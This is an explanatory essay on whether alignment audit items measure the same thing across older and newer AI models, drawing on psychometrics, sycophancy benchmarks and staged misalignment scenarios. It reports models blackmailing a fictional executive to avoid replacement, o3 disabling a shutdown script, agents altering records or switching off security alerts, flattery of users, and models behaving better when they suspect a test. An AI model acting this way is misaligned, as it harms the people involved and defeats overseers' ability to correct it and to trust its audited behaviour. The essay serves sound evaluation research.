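# Measurement invariance of alignment audit items across more capable model generations

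## Items, constructs and the condition for a fair comparison

In an alignment audit, auditors give an AI model prompts or staged scenarios and record its behaviour. They often keep the same material from one model generation to the next and interpret a falling rate of bad behaviour as progress. That interpretation depends on measurement invariance, which means that the material works the same way for older and newer models, so that a difference in results reflects a difference in the attribute under study. The idea comes from psychometrics, the statistics of psychological and educational testing, where researchers use it to decide whether a test can fairly compare groups such as men and women or speakers of two languages.

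A hypothetical auditor runs two scenarios on an older and a newer model. In the first, a user shows the model a proof with a mistake in it, says how proud he is of it and asks for an opinion. The model is sycophantic if it praises the proof to please him. In the second, the model is working in a fictional company and learns that an engineer is about to shut it down, and it has the means to blackmail him. The newer model misbehaves much less often in both scenarios.

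Real audits have reported better scores for newer models. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, a study of 16 models from several developers, found a blackmail rate of 0.96 for Claude Opus 4. *Teaching Claude Why*, also from Anthropic, reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has a perfect score on that evaluation, meaning no blackmail. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, its published account of how it tested the model, reports a marked improvement on sycophancy over Claude Sonnet 4.6.

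Such a fall could have at least four causes. The model's disposition may have changed, as Anthropic intended when it revised its safety training after Claude 4. The newer model may read the item differently. A model that cannot find the mistake in a proof will praise the proof in good faith, while a stronger successor that is just as eager to please will point the mistake out. The newer model may not believe that the company and the engineer in the scenario are real, and may behave well because it expects to be examined. Or the scoring may have changed, perhaps because the auditor replaced the model that grades the transcripts, or because the newer model flatters in a style that the old scoring rule misses.

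Models may not believe that the blackmail scenario is real. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* discusses an expanded version of the suite, and the software developer Simon Willison quotes the passage in which Anthropic declined to report full results. Haiku 4.5 had shown "many clear examples of verbalized evaluation awareness" in all three families of scenario (blackmail, attempted murder, and framing someone for financial crimes), and Anthropic expected that the model was often aware of being tested without saying so. Anthropic counts its run of perfect scores from this model, whose behaviour on the wider suite it did not trust as representative.

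An independent study of similar scenarios, *From 8B to Frontier*, covered 22 models from 9 developers under five sets of instructions. Three Claude models (Opus 4.7, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6) and two OpenAI models (GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4) misbehaved in 0–1% of runs in every condition, even when the prompt stated that no human would review their actions. DeepSeek V3.2's rate reached 100% in the murder scenario, so the scenarios can still elicit misbehaviour from a fairly recent model. This doesn't explain why the other five behaved well. They may have recognised the scenarios as tests, since a test could well include a statement that nobody is watching.

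### The terms

An *audit item* is one prompt or scenario together with its scoring rule. An auditor who changes the *judge* (the model, rule or person that scores a response) may therefore change the item, even if the prompt stays the same. A *safe response* scores 1, misbehaviour scores 0, and the *misbehaviour rate* is the share of responses that score 0.

The *construct* is the attribute the auditor wants the item to measure, such as sycophancy or readiness to take harmful actions. Any one item covers only a small part of its construct. After reporting progress on the original blackmail evaluations, Anthropic described four further failure modes in frontier models, including an agent that altered records and one that hid a code change. A zero on the blackmail item therefore leaves much of the construct unexamined. The problem is common in the field. *Measuring what Matters*, a review of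 445 language-model benchmarks by 29 experts, found that recurring weaknesses in how researchers defined the phenomenon, chose the tasks and scored the answers undermine the resulting claims.

A *respondent* is whatever supplies one row of the data, whether a model, a checkpoint saved during training, or a model under one configuration. The textbook *AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025) arranges evaluation results as a matrix with respondents in the rows and items in the columns. According to the book, a row for agent tasks represents a model plus its scaffold, the software that handles tools and recovers from errors, so an ability estimate partly reflects the scaffold. The same is true of safety estimates. If the older model ran in an old scaffold and the newer model in a new one, their rows differ in both model and scaffold.

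The *latent trait*, written θ, is a respondent's unobserved standing on the construct, with higher values for safer behaviour. Truong and Koyejo use a thermometer to distinguish scoring from measuring. The height of the mercury is a score, and people trust it as a measurement of temperature because they understand how heat makes mercury expand. A misbehaviour rate is also a score, and using it as a measurement requires some explanation of how θ produces responses.

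*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition, stated or not, that it is being tested. Auditors can count the stated cases but need indirect evidence for the unstated ones, and different measures can disagree. Zvi's *Claude Opus 4.8* reports that the model verbalised awareness more than recent models did, while data from Petri, an automated auditing tool, suggested the opposite. Anthropic seemed confident that the Petri result was wrong. Awareness also need not change behaviour. Anthropic found significantly more verbalised awareness in Sonnet 5 than in prior models but only modest behavioural effects so far, which is some evidence that the improvement in sycophancy is not entirely an artefact of this awareness.

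### A model of a single item

Item response theory supplies the missing link between trait and response. Its two-parameter model gives the probability of a safe response as

P(safe) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ turns any number into a probability. The *difficulty* b is the value of θ at which a respondent gives the safe response half the time. An item with a high b puts the model under strong pressure or temptation, and only a very safe model resists it reliably. The *discrimination* a, a positive number, sets how steeply the probability rises around that point. An item with a large a sharply separates models with θ just below b from those just above it. When a is close to zero, the item barely distinguishes safe models from unsafe ones.

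Suppose an item has a = 1.5 and b = 0. A model at θ = 0 gives the safe response in 50% of runs and a model at θ = 1 in about 82%, so the misbehaviour rate falls from 50% to 18%.

The overall misbehaviour rate on a suite counts every item equally. Truong and Koyejo show that this total keeps all the information about θ only when every item has the same discrimination, a case psychometricians call the Rasch model. Otherwise, some items should count more than others. A difference in a or b between the two generations is a bigger problem, because it makes even a perfectly weighted total misleading.

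### Meredith's definition

Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, gave what has become the standard definition, and credited it to Mellenbergh. In the notation that Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, use for it, a set of responses X is measurement invariant if

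F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ)

for every value of the trait and every group. Here F is the probability distribution of the responses, ξ is the latent trait (the θ of the item model) and g is the group, which for an audit means the older or the newer generation. Wu, Li and Zumbo put it in words: the probability of an observed score, given the true score and the group, equals its probability given the true score alone. Once someone knows how safe a model is, learning its generation should not improve the prediction of its response.

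Meredith's own data on cognitive tests provide an example. He analysed the scores of 86 women and 71 men, all aged about 53, on 12 tests. Some of the sex differences reflected broad abilities that several tests share, while others were specific to a single test. On Information, a general knowledge subtest of the Wechsler adult intelligence scale, the shared abilities did not fully explain the sex difference, and Meredith thought the rest was almost certainly due to the men's better education. If a man and a woman have equal ability but the man had more schooling, he will tend to know more of the answers. Sex then helps to predict the Information score even with ability held fixed, so the test does not meet the definition. Meredith also fitted a model that attributed all sex differences to the shared abilities and held the remaining variation in each test equal for both sexes, and it fitted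 the data poorly (p = 0.002).

The differences in the shared abilities do not violate the definition. Meredith assumes throughout that trait and group are related. Invariance allows the newer generation to be safer by any margin, but it rules out a difference in response between an older and a newer model that are equally safe.

The item model shows how easily the two get confused. Keep the item with a = 1.5 and b = 0, and let the older model stand at θ = 0:

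- If the newer model stands at θ = 1 and the item has not changed, the misbehaviour rate falls from 50% to 18%. This is a real group difference.
- If the newer model also stands at θ = 0 but the item has become easier for it, with b = −1, the rate again falls from 50% to 18%. This is item bias, and the newer model is no safer than the old one.

The formula contains only the difference θ − b, so the response rate on one item cannot separate these cases. More items help if some of them keep their difficulty, because the biased item can then be compared with them. But if every item became easier by the same amount, no statistic computed from the responses can detect the change, because adding one constant to every b and to the newer models' θ leaves all the probabilities unchanged. This is a problem for alignment audits, since a general suspicion of tests could plausibly shift the difficulty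 of a whole suite at once.

Meredith also argued that item bias probably depends on latent variables irrelevant to what the test's constructors set out to measure. If responses depend on a second trait as well as the intended one, and the groups differ on the second trait, then people matched on the intended trait will still respond differently. In the Information example, the second trait is schooling. In an audit, it could be evaluation awareness, or the mathematical skill needed to find the mistake in the proof. Whether such a trait counts as irrelevant depends on the construct. Awareness would not be a source of bias if an auditor only wanted to know how models behave in situations they take for tests, but few auditors run blackmail scenarios for that purpose.

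Invariance holds with respect to a particular grouping, and Meredith warns that the same test may be invariant for one grouping but not for another. For example, a test that works the same way for men and women may stop doing so when they are also divided by age. An item that works the same way across developers or languages therefore still needs testing across generations. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) reports no known systematic application of cross-lingual invariance testing to language-model benchmarks, and there seems to be no published invariance test of alignment items across model generations.

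Sühr and colleagues call invariance a necessary condition for valid comparisons between populations. They write that if an instrument does not work equally well in two groups, either the test is flawed or the construct differs between the groups. Meredith, however, called the various forms of invariance enormously useful idealisations that nobody can conclusively establish in practice.

### Degrees of invariance

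Researchers usually test for weaker conditions in sequence, by fitting and comparing factor models. In the simplest such model the response to item i is

X_i = α_i + λ_i ξ + ε_i.

The loading λ_i measures how strongly the response depends on the trait, the intercept α_i is the expected response when the trait is zero, and ε_i is the residual. For items scored 0 or 1, thresholds replace intercepts. Loadings then correspond to item discriminations, and thresholds to item difficulties.

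| Condition | What is equal in both generations | Comparison it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Configural invariance | The pattern: which items load on which factors | Whether the items group together in the same way; no comparison of sizes |
| Metric invariance | The pattern and the loadings | How traits vary and how they relate to one another |
| Scalar invariance | The pattern, the loadings, and the intercepts or thresholds | Average trait levels, as in "the newer generation is less sycophantic" |

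Claims of progress usually compare averages, so they need scalar invariance. Meredith set the stricter standard that anyone who puts a test to practical use should also have equal variance of the remainder ε_i.

The linear model can make loadings appear to differ between groups that share the same response curve. Meredith describes groups drawn from different stretches of one S-shaped curve. A straight line fits each stretch well, but the slopes differ, and so do the loadings. This could happen when an older generation falls in the middle of the curve and a newer one scores close to perfect, near the top. The two-parameter model is less prone to this problem because it includes the S-shaped curve.

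*Differential item functioning*, or DIF, applies the same idea to one item at a time. An item shows DIF if respondents matched on the latent trait answer it differently depending on their group. If an item has no DIF, a higher rate of safe responses in one group indicates that the group stands higher on the trait. Such an item can also serve as an *anchor item*, which the analyst assumes works the same way in both groups and uses to match respondents or set the scale.

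Matching on ability is the hard part, and DIF statistics differ mainly in how they do it. The study across languages did not match at all. Language itself affects a model's overall performance, so the researchers considered matching on ability ill-defined and instead checked whether the items kept the same rank order of estimated parameters in every language. The same difficulty arises across model generations, but checking rank order only partly solves it, because the order stays the same if every item becomes easier by the same amount.

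### Why a narrow confidence interval does not settle the matter

Audit results often come with confidence intervals, but a narrow interval doesn't show whether the model or the item changed. Suppose the newer model misbehaves in 180 of 1,000 independent runs of the item above. The usual 95% interval goes from about 15.6% to 20.4%. With 10,000 runs at the same rate, it shrinks to roughly 17.2% to 18.8%. A safer model facing the old item and an unchanged model facing an easier item both have a true rate of 18%, so both yield this interval. More runs make the estimate of the rate more precise but can't distinguish the two cases. The interval concerns reliability, the stability of a score under repetition, and Truong and Koyejo make the standard point that reliability is necessary but not sufficient for validity.

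If a model blackmails in none of 1,000 runs, a one-sided 95% bound puts the true rate below about 0.3%. This perfect score gives a precise estimate of how the model responds to this item but little information about θ, because any large enough gap between θ and b predicts only safe responses, whether the trait rose or the difficulty fell. Extra variants of the item may not help either. Anthropic distrusted the Haiku 4.5 results partly because the suite consisted of many similar variants of three core scenarios, so a model that saw through one would probably see through the others. A hundred more variants would have narrowed the interval without resolving that concern.

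## Checking what a sycophancy item demands of a stronger model

A sycophancy item should measure whether a model gives way to a user against its own better judgement. To give way in this sense, the model has to know the right answer and infer what the user wants to hear. Only the tendency to yield belongs to the construct, but knowledge and inference tend to improve from one generation to the next, so the rate of sycophantic answers can change while the tendency to yield stays the same.

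### From the user's view to the model's answer

In an invented item, the user hints at a mistaken view without stating it, and both models know the right answer. The older, weaker model infers the user's view in 50% of runs and yields in 40% of those, so its misbehaviour rate is 0.50 × 0.40 = 20%. The newer model infers the view in 95% of runs and yields in 25% of those, so its rate is 0.95 × 0.25, or about 24%. The newer model looks worse even though it yields less often when it infers the user's view. The arithmetic assumes that neither model agrees with the user for any other reason, such as making the same mistake on its own.

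To match the older model's 20%, the newer model would have to yield in only about 21% of the cases where it infers the user's view (0.20/0.95). If both models yielded in 25% of such cases, the older would score 12.5% and the newer 24%. Such an item is not invariant in Meredith's sense, because its scores also depend on a second trait, the ability to infer users' views.

Gaps in knowledge usually distort the comparison in the other direction. Let k be the probability that the model knows the answer, d the probability that it then detects the user's view, and y the probability that it yields when it has done both. Let m be the probability that a model without the answer agrees with the user anyway. Then

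P(agreement) = k·d·y + (1 − k)·m.

Suppose that the user now states his view outright, so d = 1, and that both models have y = 0.25 and m = 0.80. If the older model knows the answer 60% of the time and the newer one 95% of the time, the older model agrees with the user in 47% of runs and the newer one in 28%. An auditor would report a large fall in sycophancy, all of it due to better knowledge. Scores on an item like this would also rise with general capability.

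An audit of how often users encounter sycophancy should report the totals, 20% and 24%, because a flattering answer is no better for the user when the model had to guess his opinion first. A developer who claims to have trained the tendency out of a model needs y, which is 40% and 25%.

Some direct evidence links sycophancy to how accurately a model infers the user's views. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 US students use a chatbot for two weeks. The researchers then asked GPT 4.1 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 to explain policies on ten political topics, with and without each student's conversation history. The students rated how closely each explanation reflected their own views on a four-point scale. The history alone made no significant difference, but ratings rose by roughly 0.25 to 0.5 points when the model could accurately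 infer the student's politics.

Jain and colleagues measured inference by asking each model to guess the student's politics and letting the student judge the guess. GPT 4.1 Mini's guesses were broadly accurate for 71% of the students and Claude Sonnet 4's for 45%. An auditor could use such a figure to estimate d, but it may partly reflect willingness to guess, because the models could decline. GPT 4.1 Mini had also produced the original conversations. Students whose politics are easy to infer may differ from the others in further ways, so the association between inference and mirroring does not prove that inference causes the mirroring.

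In models that reason before answering, sycophancy seems to develop during the reasoning. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) reports on probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, in four such models. The probes predicted sycophancy with 55–68% accuracy at the end of the prompt (chance is 50%) and 73–78% by the sentence in which the model sided with the user. The paper concludes that no bias is present when the model has just read the prompt, which seems too strong because a better classifier might find one. Still, a newer model that reasons at length goes through a process that an older model answering immediately does not, and the auditor should record that difference in configuration.

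### Which ability matters for which item

When a sycophancy item states the user's opinion, the model doesn't have to infer it. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) added a user's incorrect opinion to questions and found that models agreed with it 63.7% of the time on average (range 46.6% to 95.1%). The result still depends on the model's knowledge, because a model that would have answered wrongly without the opinion may also give the user's answer. Wang and colleagues therefore also report accuracy without the opinion. If the item only describes the user's identity, such as his job and the party he votes for, the model must also infer his opinion, so a weak model can pass by missing the hint.

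Neutral answers to opinion items are also hard to interpret. *Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs* (2026) tested Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini. These models agreed with the user much less than GPT-3.5-era models had in earlier experiments, and they took neutral positions more often. The paper plausibly credits measures against sycophancy, but a neutral answer can also be a way to avoid contradicting the user. If the scoring rule counts everything short of agreement as safe, a model that has learned to be evasive gets the same score as one that has learned to disagree.

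Pushback items start with a correct answer from the model. The user then objects, often with just "Are you sure?", and the auditor records whether the model changes its answer. Because each generation answers different questions correctly, the set of test questions differs between them. The older model faces objections mostly on easy questions, while the newer one also faces them on hard questions it only just got right, where it may well change its answer more often. Comparing the models only on questions both answer correctly removes much of this effect, though the newer model will probably still be more confident on them.

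Confidence matters because changing one's answer can be reasonable. Suppose that users object to a correct answer 20% of the time and to a wrong answer 80% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a model that was 70% sure of its answer should be only about 37% sure after an objection:

0.7 × 0.2 / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) ≈ 0.37.

When a user pushes back on a question with two options, the less confident model should switch its answer. A model that was 98% sure should still be about 92% sure after the pushback, so it should keep its answer. Neither model is sycophantic, but a pushback item would show the more confident one as an improvement.

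Atwell and colleagues build this into their definition. According to the summary in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026), they treat sycophancy as a departure from Bayesian rationality, with models updating too far toward the user's belief. The definition also works for questions with no known answer. But Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* that someone then has to specify the rational baseline. In the calculation above, the baseline depends on the 20% and the 80%, and an auditor rarely knows such figures for real users. One result from Wang and colleagues does suggest deference more than reasoning. When they varied whether the user claimed to be at a beginner, intermediate or advanced level, agreement changed by at most 4.4 points for any model. A careful reasoner would normally give an expert's opinion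 more weight, although a bare claim of expertise is weak evidence.

The benchmark SycoDrift, described in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), labels each user claim by whether it is valid, how much is at stake and how open the question is, so that the grader can tell appropriate agreement from agreement with a claim that needed correcting.

In a false-premise item, the user assumes something false and the model has to notice. Schessl (2026), in *Sycophancy as Material Failure under Pushback Loading*, analysed conversations from SYCON-Bench, a public benchmark in which the user keeps pressing over several turns. Models gave way in 33.8% of debates, 65.9% of false-premise conversations and 76.4% of conversations built on biased questions. In the false-premise set, the topic accounted for far more of the variation in outcomes than the model did (variance components of 0.128 and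 0.017). This could happen if almost every model misses certain premises. Schessl's explanation is that some pushback is more convincing, and the variance figures fit both explanations.

False-premise items are also hard to score. Schessl compared two judges, GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5, on 50 debate conversations and 50 false-premise conversations. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and reaches 1 when judges always agree, was 0.88 for the debates and 0.36 for the false premises. A change in the sycophancy rate on false-premise items could easily come from a change of judge.

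Items that ask for feedback on weak work, like the flawed proof in the earlier example, require the model to detect the weakness. Some items also test whether the model obeys instructions. *The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026) includes a prompt in which the user claims to have invented a new colour and tells the model to call it a breakthrough. A model that follows instructions better will be more inclined to comply. Before seeing the results, the item's author should decide whether complying counts as sycophancy.

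*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) presents the same conflict from each party's side. This design doesn't need a known right answer, because a model that tells both parties they did nothing wrong has contradicted itself. An erratic model will occasionally do this by chance, so it would make sense to compare these cases with those in which the model blames both.

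### What researchers count as sycophancy

Separating a model's tendency to yield from related abilities assumes that people agree on what yielding is. To examine this, Ye and colleagues reviewed 70 papers and sorted the behaviours labelled sycophancy by whether the model responds to the user's position or to the user as a person, and whether it does so explicitly or implicitly. Forty-four papers covered explicit agreement with a user's factual or logical error. Only one covered implicit deference to the user's competence or character, such as lowering standards without saying so.

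They then surveyed 106 researchers, all with at least one relevant publication, of whom 47 had written papers in the review. Each rated 24 short descriptions of AI behaviour from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Although 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem, their ratings of particular behaviours differed widely. The intraclass correlation for a single rater, which Schessl and others cite, was 0.184 (95% interval 0.117 to 0.312), so less than a fifth of the variance in individual ratings came from differences between the behaviours.

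The correlation for the average of all 106 ratings was 0.960. Ye and colleagues treat the gap between the two figures as evidence that the construct is fragmented, but the gap is a product of averaging. The standard formula for the reliability of a mean gives

106 × 0.184 / (1 + 105 × 0.184) ≈ 0.96.

The low single-rater figure is the real evidence of disagreement, though it may overstate it, because this type of coefficient counts two experts as disagreeing if they rank the behaviours identically but one gives higher marks throughout. By the same formula, a panel would need about 18 such experts for its average to reach a reliability of 0.80, and few audits can afford that many for every item.

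The experts agreed more about some behaviours than others. Changing from a correct to an incorrect answer after pushback received the highest rating. Deference to the user's position got similar ratings whether it was explicit (1.13 on average) or implicit (1.20). For behaviour directed at the user as a person, explicit forms such as flattery averaged 1.15, but implicit forms averaged 0.14, close to neutral. If a newer model stops praising bad work and starts leaving out criticism instead, many experts would say it has become less sycophantic, while others would say its sycophancy has only become subtler.

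Benchmarks show the same split. Ye and colleagues note that Gemini ranks as the most sycophantic model tested on SycEval, which tests whether models give in to factual rebuttals, but the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT, which tests social validation and acceptance of a user's framing. They also cite Vennemeyer and colleagues, who could adjust sycophantic agreement and sycophantic praise separately inside a model. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, had already counted five core ways of measuring sycophancy and criticised the field for not checking whether people perceive the behaviour as sycophantic. An overall sycophancy score can therefore change with the mix of items as well as with the model.

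### From the early scaling results to comparisons of versions

The belief that stronger models are more sycophantic goes back to Perez and colleagues (2022), who used language models to write many behavioural tests. *From Preference Data to Personalization* summarises their finding that larger models more often repeated a user's preferred answer. Sharma and colleagues (2023) then found sycophancy in five AI assistants on free-form tasks, where the assistants matched users' views, conceded factual points or copied users' mistakes. In the items Perez and colleagues used, the user reveals political beliefs or an identity, so larger models may have repeated the preferred answer more often partly because they were better at inferring it. The 2022 models are also long out of date, so the result is weak evidence about whether stronger models today are more or less sycophantic.

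Later claims about scale need careful reading. *Beacon* (Pandey, Puniya and colleagues, 2025) presents 420 items in which the model chooses between a principled answer and a sycophantic one. It describes four sub-types of failure: hedging, preferring a polite tone, putting comfort before analysis, and preferring polished prose to sound reasoning. According to the abstract, these sub-types are stable and grow with model capacity.

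The results do not support this. Pandey and colleagues tested twelve models on 75 of the items. Mixtral 8×7B, with about 47 billion parameters, chose the principled answer 96% of the time, compared with 94.7% for DeepSeek Chat V3.1, which has 671 billion. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B scored 88% and 86.7%. The lowest scores were 16% for GPT-OSS 120B and zero for both Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1. Pandey and colleagues attribute the very low scores mainly to answers in the wrong format, which they counted as errors, and they write in their own discussion that larger or instruction-tuned models generally made fewer mistakes.

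The evidence for sub-types is also weak. Mixtral got three items wrong, so the finding that two-thirds of its failures concerned tone is based on two answers. Each model also labelled its own failures. The instructions told the model to favour principled dissent, so a model could score well by following them. Picking the better of two prepared answers is also a different task from writing one for a user who wants praise. Beacon is probably best seen as a test of whether models recognise sycophancy when told to look for it.

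Keough's audit tested eight variants of Gemini 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0 on 350 prompts in seven categories. A judge scored each response for sycophancy from 1 to 5. Without special instructions, the mean rose from 1.90 in generation 2.0 to 2.64 in generation 2.5, then fell to 2.01 in generation 3.0. Size had no consistent effect either. Gemini 2.5 Pro was more sycophantic than the smaller 2.5 Flash across all conditions (1.94 against 1.71), while in generation 3.0 a Pro variant was slightly less sycophantic than Flash (1.46 against 1.53).

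The answer also depended on the type of prompt. Between Gemini 2.0 Flash and 3.0 Flash, the overall mean rose from 1.86 to 2.08, but on prompts that demanded praise it fell from 2.77 to 2.64. With so few prompts per category, that fall could be noise, but the rise to 4.15 for Gemini 2.5 Pro on the same prompts is less likely to be. Keough also found that 18.8% of all responses passed a refusal-based check while scoring 3 or more for sycophancy. The check tested whether the model had carried out the request, and many of the prompts contained no request that called for a refusal.

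Keough acknowledges several weaknesses in the design. The main judge, Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, was also one of the models under test and got the best score, 1.42. The human raters who checked the judge were Keough himself and people close to him, including three relatives. Because the software did not log which judge scored each response, nobody can confirm that one judge scored them all. A second judge, DeepSeek V3, mostly agreed with the first. The deterioration in generation 2.5 is large enough to take seriously, but the best models of generations 2.0 and 3.0 scored too close together for the difference to be interpreted, and neither result shows which step changed.

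*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) plots many models by release date and finds that the first few were moderately less sycophantic than later ones, with only a small and statistically insignificant rise since 2024 (p = 0.136). This is consistent with models yielding as much as they did two years ago, but also with their yielding less. The invented models at the start of this section scored 20% and 24%, which would also look nearly flat on such a plot, although the newer one yielded far less. Developers' claims of progress have the same problem, and Ye and colleagues call for independent work on whether sycophancy has decreased and, if so, which type.

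### Reviewing an item before testing a newer model

A reviewer can go through the following checks with the item's text, its scoring rule and a few trial runs on both generations.

1. Write down what the model has to know, what it has to infer about the user, and which response counts as yielding. If two reviewers give different answers, rewrite the item.
2. Put the bare question to both models several times, with nothing about the user in it. Compare the generations only on questions that both reliably answer correctly, and report how many questions this removes.
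3. In a separate conversation, ask each model what the user believes or hopes to hear. If the newer model does much better, state the user's view outright, or report the rate of yielding among cases where the model can infer it. Asking may prompt an inference that the model would not have made unasked, so treat the figure as an upper estimate.
4. For pushback, check that the objection contains no new evidence and that the original answer is beyond dispute. Otherwise, decide in advance how much of a change would be reasonable.
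5. Look for explicit instructions to agree or to praise. Remove them, unless the item is meant to test whether the model obeys them.
6. Try the scoring rule on a neutral answer, on a refusal that opens with flattery, and on polite feedback that leaves out the main fault. Give neutral answers a separate code so that a shift toward evasion stays visible.
7. Label the item as concerning the user's position or person, and as explicit or implicit. Report results by type before combining them.
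8. Read a sample of the newer model's answers, and its reasoning where available, for interpretations that the item's author did not intend, including any sign that the model does not take the user to be real.

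## Checking whether a stronger model believes a misaligned-action scenario

A misaligned-action item puts a model into an invented situation, gives it the means to do harm, and records whether it does any. The result tells us about the model's disposition only if the model understands the situation as the item's author meant it. A sycophancy item requires the model to believe that one user is real, while a blackmail item requires it to believe that a whole company is real and to find the harmful action by itself.

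### What the scenario takes for granted

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), which recorded the 96% blackmail rate for Claude Opus 4, is the best-known study of this kind. According to *Good Models, Bad Choices*, a summary of the study, the researchers gave each model a mission to promote US industrial competitiveness and let it send email inside a fictional company. The model then came across emails showing that the company was dropping this national focus and would replace the model immediately, and that the executive in charge was hiding an affair. The model also learned that the decision-makers were unavailable and would not change their minds, which ruled out milder options.

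Every model blackmailed at least some of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 95% of runs, close to Opus 4's rate, followed by GPT-4.1 at 80% and DeepSeek-R1 at 79%. When the researchers removed the threats to the model and its goals, the models behaved harmlessly with a single exception, so they were evidently responding to the content of the emails.

A run measures readiness to blackmail only if the model takes the situation as real, understands the stakes, recognizes that the affair gives it leverage, and identifies which instructions it must follow. Weaker and stronger models tend to fail these conditions in different ways.

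| Assumption | Possible failure in a weaker model | Possible failure in a stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| The situation is real | Rejects a plausible detail because its own knowledge is out of date | Recognises the emails as material for a test |
| The stakes are clear | Doesn't connect the emails with its own replacement | Works out that the threat is less serious than the author intended |
| The harmful option is visible | Misses the leverage, or bungles the email | Finds a harmless way out that the author overlooked |
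| The binding instructions are clear | Mistakes a remark in an email for an order | Notices a loophole or a conflict between instructions and picks a convenient reading |

A weaker model's failures often look like good behaviour. Anthropic counted a run as blackmail only if a judge, Claude Sonnet 3.7, identified an attempt and a text search also found the correct email address and some threatening words. This guards against false positives, but a model that writes the threat and sends it to the wrong address presumably scores as safe. A model that doesn't notice the leverage also scores as safe, just as a model that misses a user's hint does in a sycophancy item. The blackmail rate can therefore rise just because models understand the scenario better.

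Incompetence can also look like misbehaviour when the harm consists of doing a job badly. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), the UK AI Security Institute tested whether four models would sabotage safety research. An automated grader flagged some runs as sabotage, but the researchers read a subset of these and found only false alarms.

Even a capable model may miss a harm that it is able to recognise. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, describe a scenario in which a founder who is closing his company asks an agent to tidy up the accounts. In one run, GPT-5.5 replaced the record of a $35,000 payment to the founder with a generic entry. In another, it recognised that the figures would mislead investors and refused to send them out. Lynch and colleagues want auditors to establish whether a model failed to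 see the harm or saw it and went ahead, because the two call for different safeguards. The distinction also matters when comparing model generations, since harmful compliance may fall because newer models notice the harm more often.

A model may not believe a scenario is real just because the prompt says so. *VirtualCrime* (2026), a study of simulated crimes, varied whether the prompt claimed that a user would carry out the model's plans in the real world. DeepSeek-R1 rated the claim credible in 41.8% of runs under one wording and 94.5% under another. For GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two Claude models, the rate was at or near 0% under every wording. Adding such a claim to an audit item may therefore change the item for some models but not others.

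Models may not believe an accurate scenario either, because they judge it against what they think they know. In his talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn of the evaluation organisation Apollo Research describes a test that required OpenAI's o4-mini to accept a claim about its successor. The model rejected any successor called o4 or o5 and insisted that the next model had to be GPT-5, so Apollo rewrote the set-up. Models are also often wrong about the date. If an auditor adapts a scenario to an older model's false beliefs, a newer model with more accurate beliefs may find it implausible.

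### Shutdown resistance and conflicting instructions

In 2025 researchers disagreed publicly about whether tests of shutdown resistance had made clear which instruction the models had to follow. Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies risks from AI, gave models simple maths problems and warned them partway through that the computer would shut down. OpenAI's o3 sometimes disabled the shutdown script and kept working, even when instructed to allow the shutdown.

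Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind examined this behaviour in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). They suspected that the model faced conflicting instructions to finish the problems and to accept the shutdown. When they told the model that the shutdown took priority over the problems, it stopped resisting. Palisade followed up with *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), which varied how clearly and firmly the prompt gave the shutdown instruction. The wording made a large difference, but some models still sometimes interfered when explicitly told not to. Ambiguity therefore seems to explain much of the original result but not everything Palisade found later.

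The ambiguous prompt is a poor item for comparing generations, whichever view is right. A newer model that is better at guessing which instruction the user cares about more will resist less, even if its willingness to be shut down hasn't changed. An auditor can run the item with and without a statement of which instruction takes priority. If the newer model resists less than the older one only on the ambiguous version, better interpretation of the prompt is the more likely cause.

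Such misreadings also happen outside tests. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a case inside OpenAI in which an agent switched off security alerts because it misread a user's instruction not to send Slack messages as covering them. In the blackmail study, however, direct instructions not to use personal affairs as leverage reduced the harmful behaviour without eliminating it, according to the technology news site The Decoder, so ambiguity can't fully explain that behaviour.

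### How rising awareness lowers the observed rate

Suppose that a model misbehaves in 2% of the runs in which it recognises a test and in 20% of those in which it doesn't. If w is the share of runs with recognition, then

observed rate = w × (rate if aware) + (1 − w) × (rate if unaware).

An older and a newer model might both misbehave in 2% of the runs where they recognise the test and 20% of the runs where they don't. If the older model recognises the test in 10% of runs, its observed misbehaviour rate is 0.1 × 2% + 0.9 × 20% = 18.2%. If the newer model recognises it in 60% of runs, its observed rate is 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 20% = 9.2%. The observed rate has roughly halved with no change in disposition. If neither model ever suspected a test in real use, both would misbehave 20% of the time.

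Excluding the runs in which the model says it is being tested would fully correct for this only if models always stated their suspicion. Suppose both models mention it in half of the runs in which they have it. After the auditor removes those runs, the older model's rate is 18.1/95, or about 19.1%, and the newer model's is 8.6/70, or about 12.3%. Much of the spurious improvement remains because unstated suspicion is common in the newer model's remaining runs.

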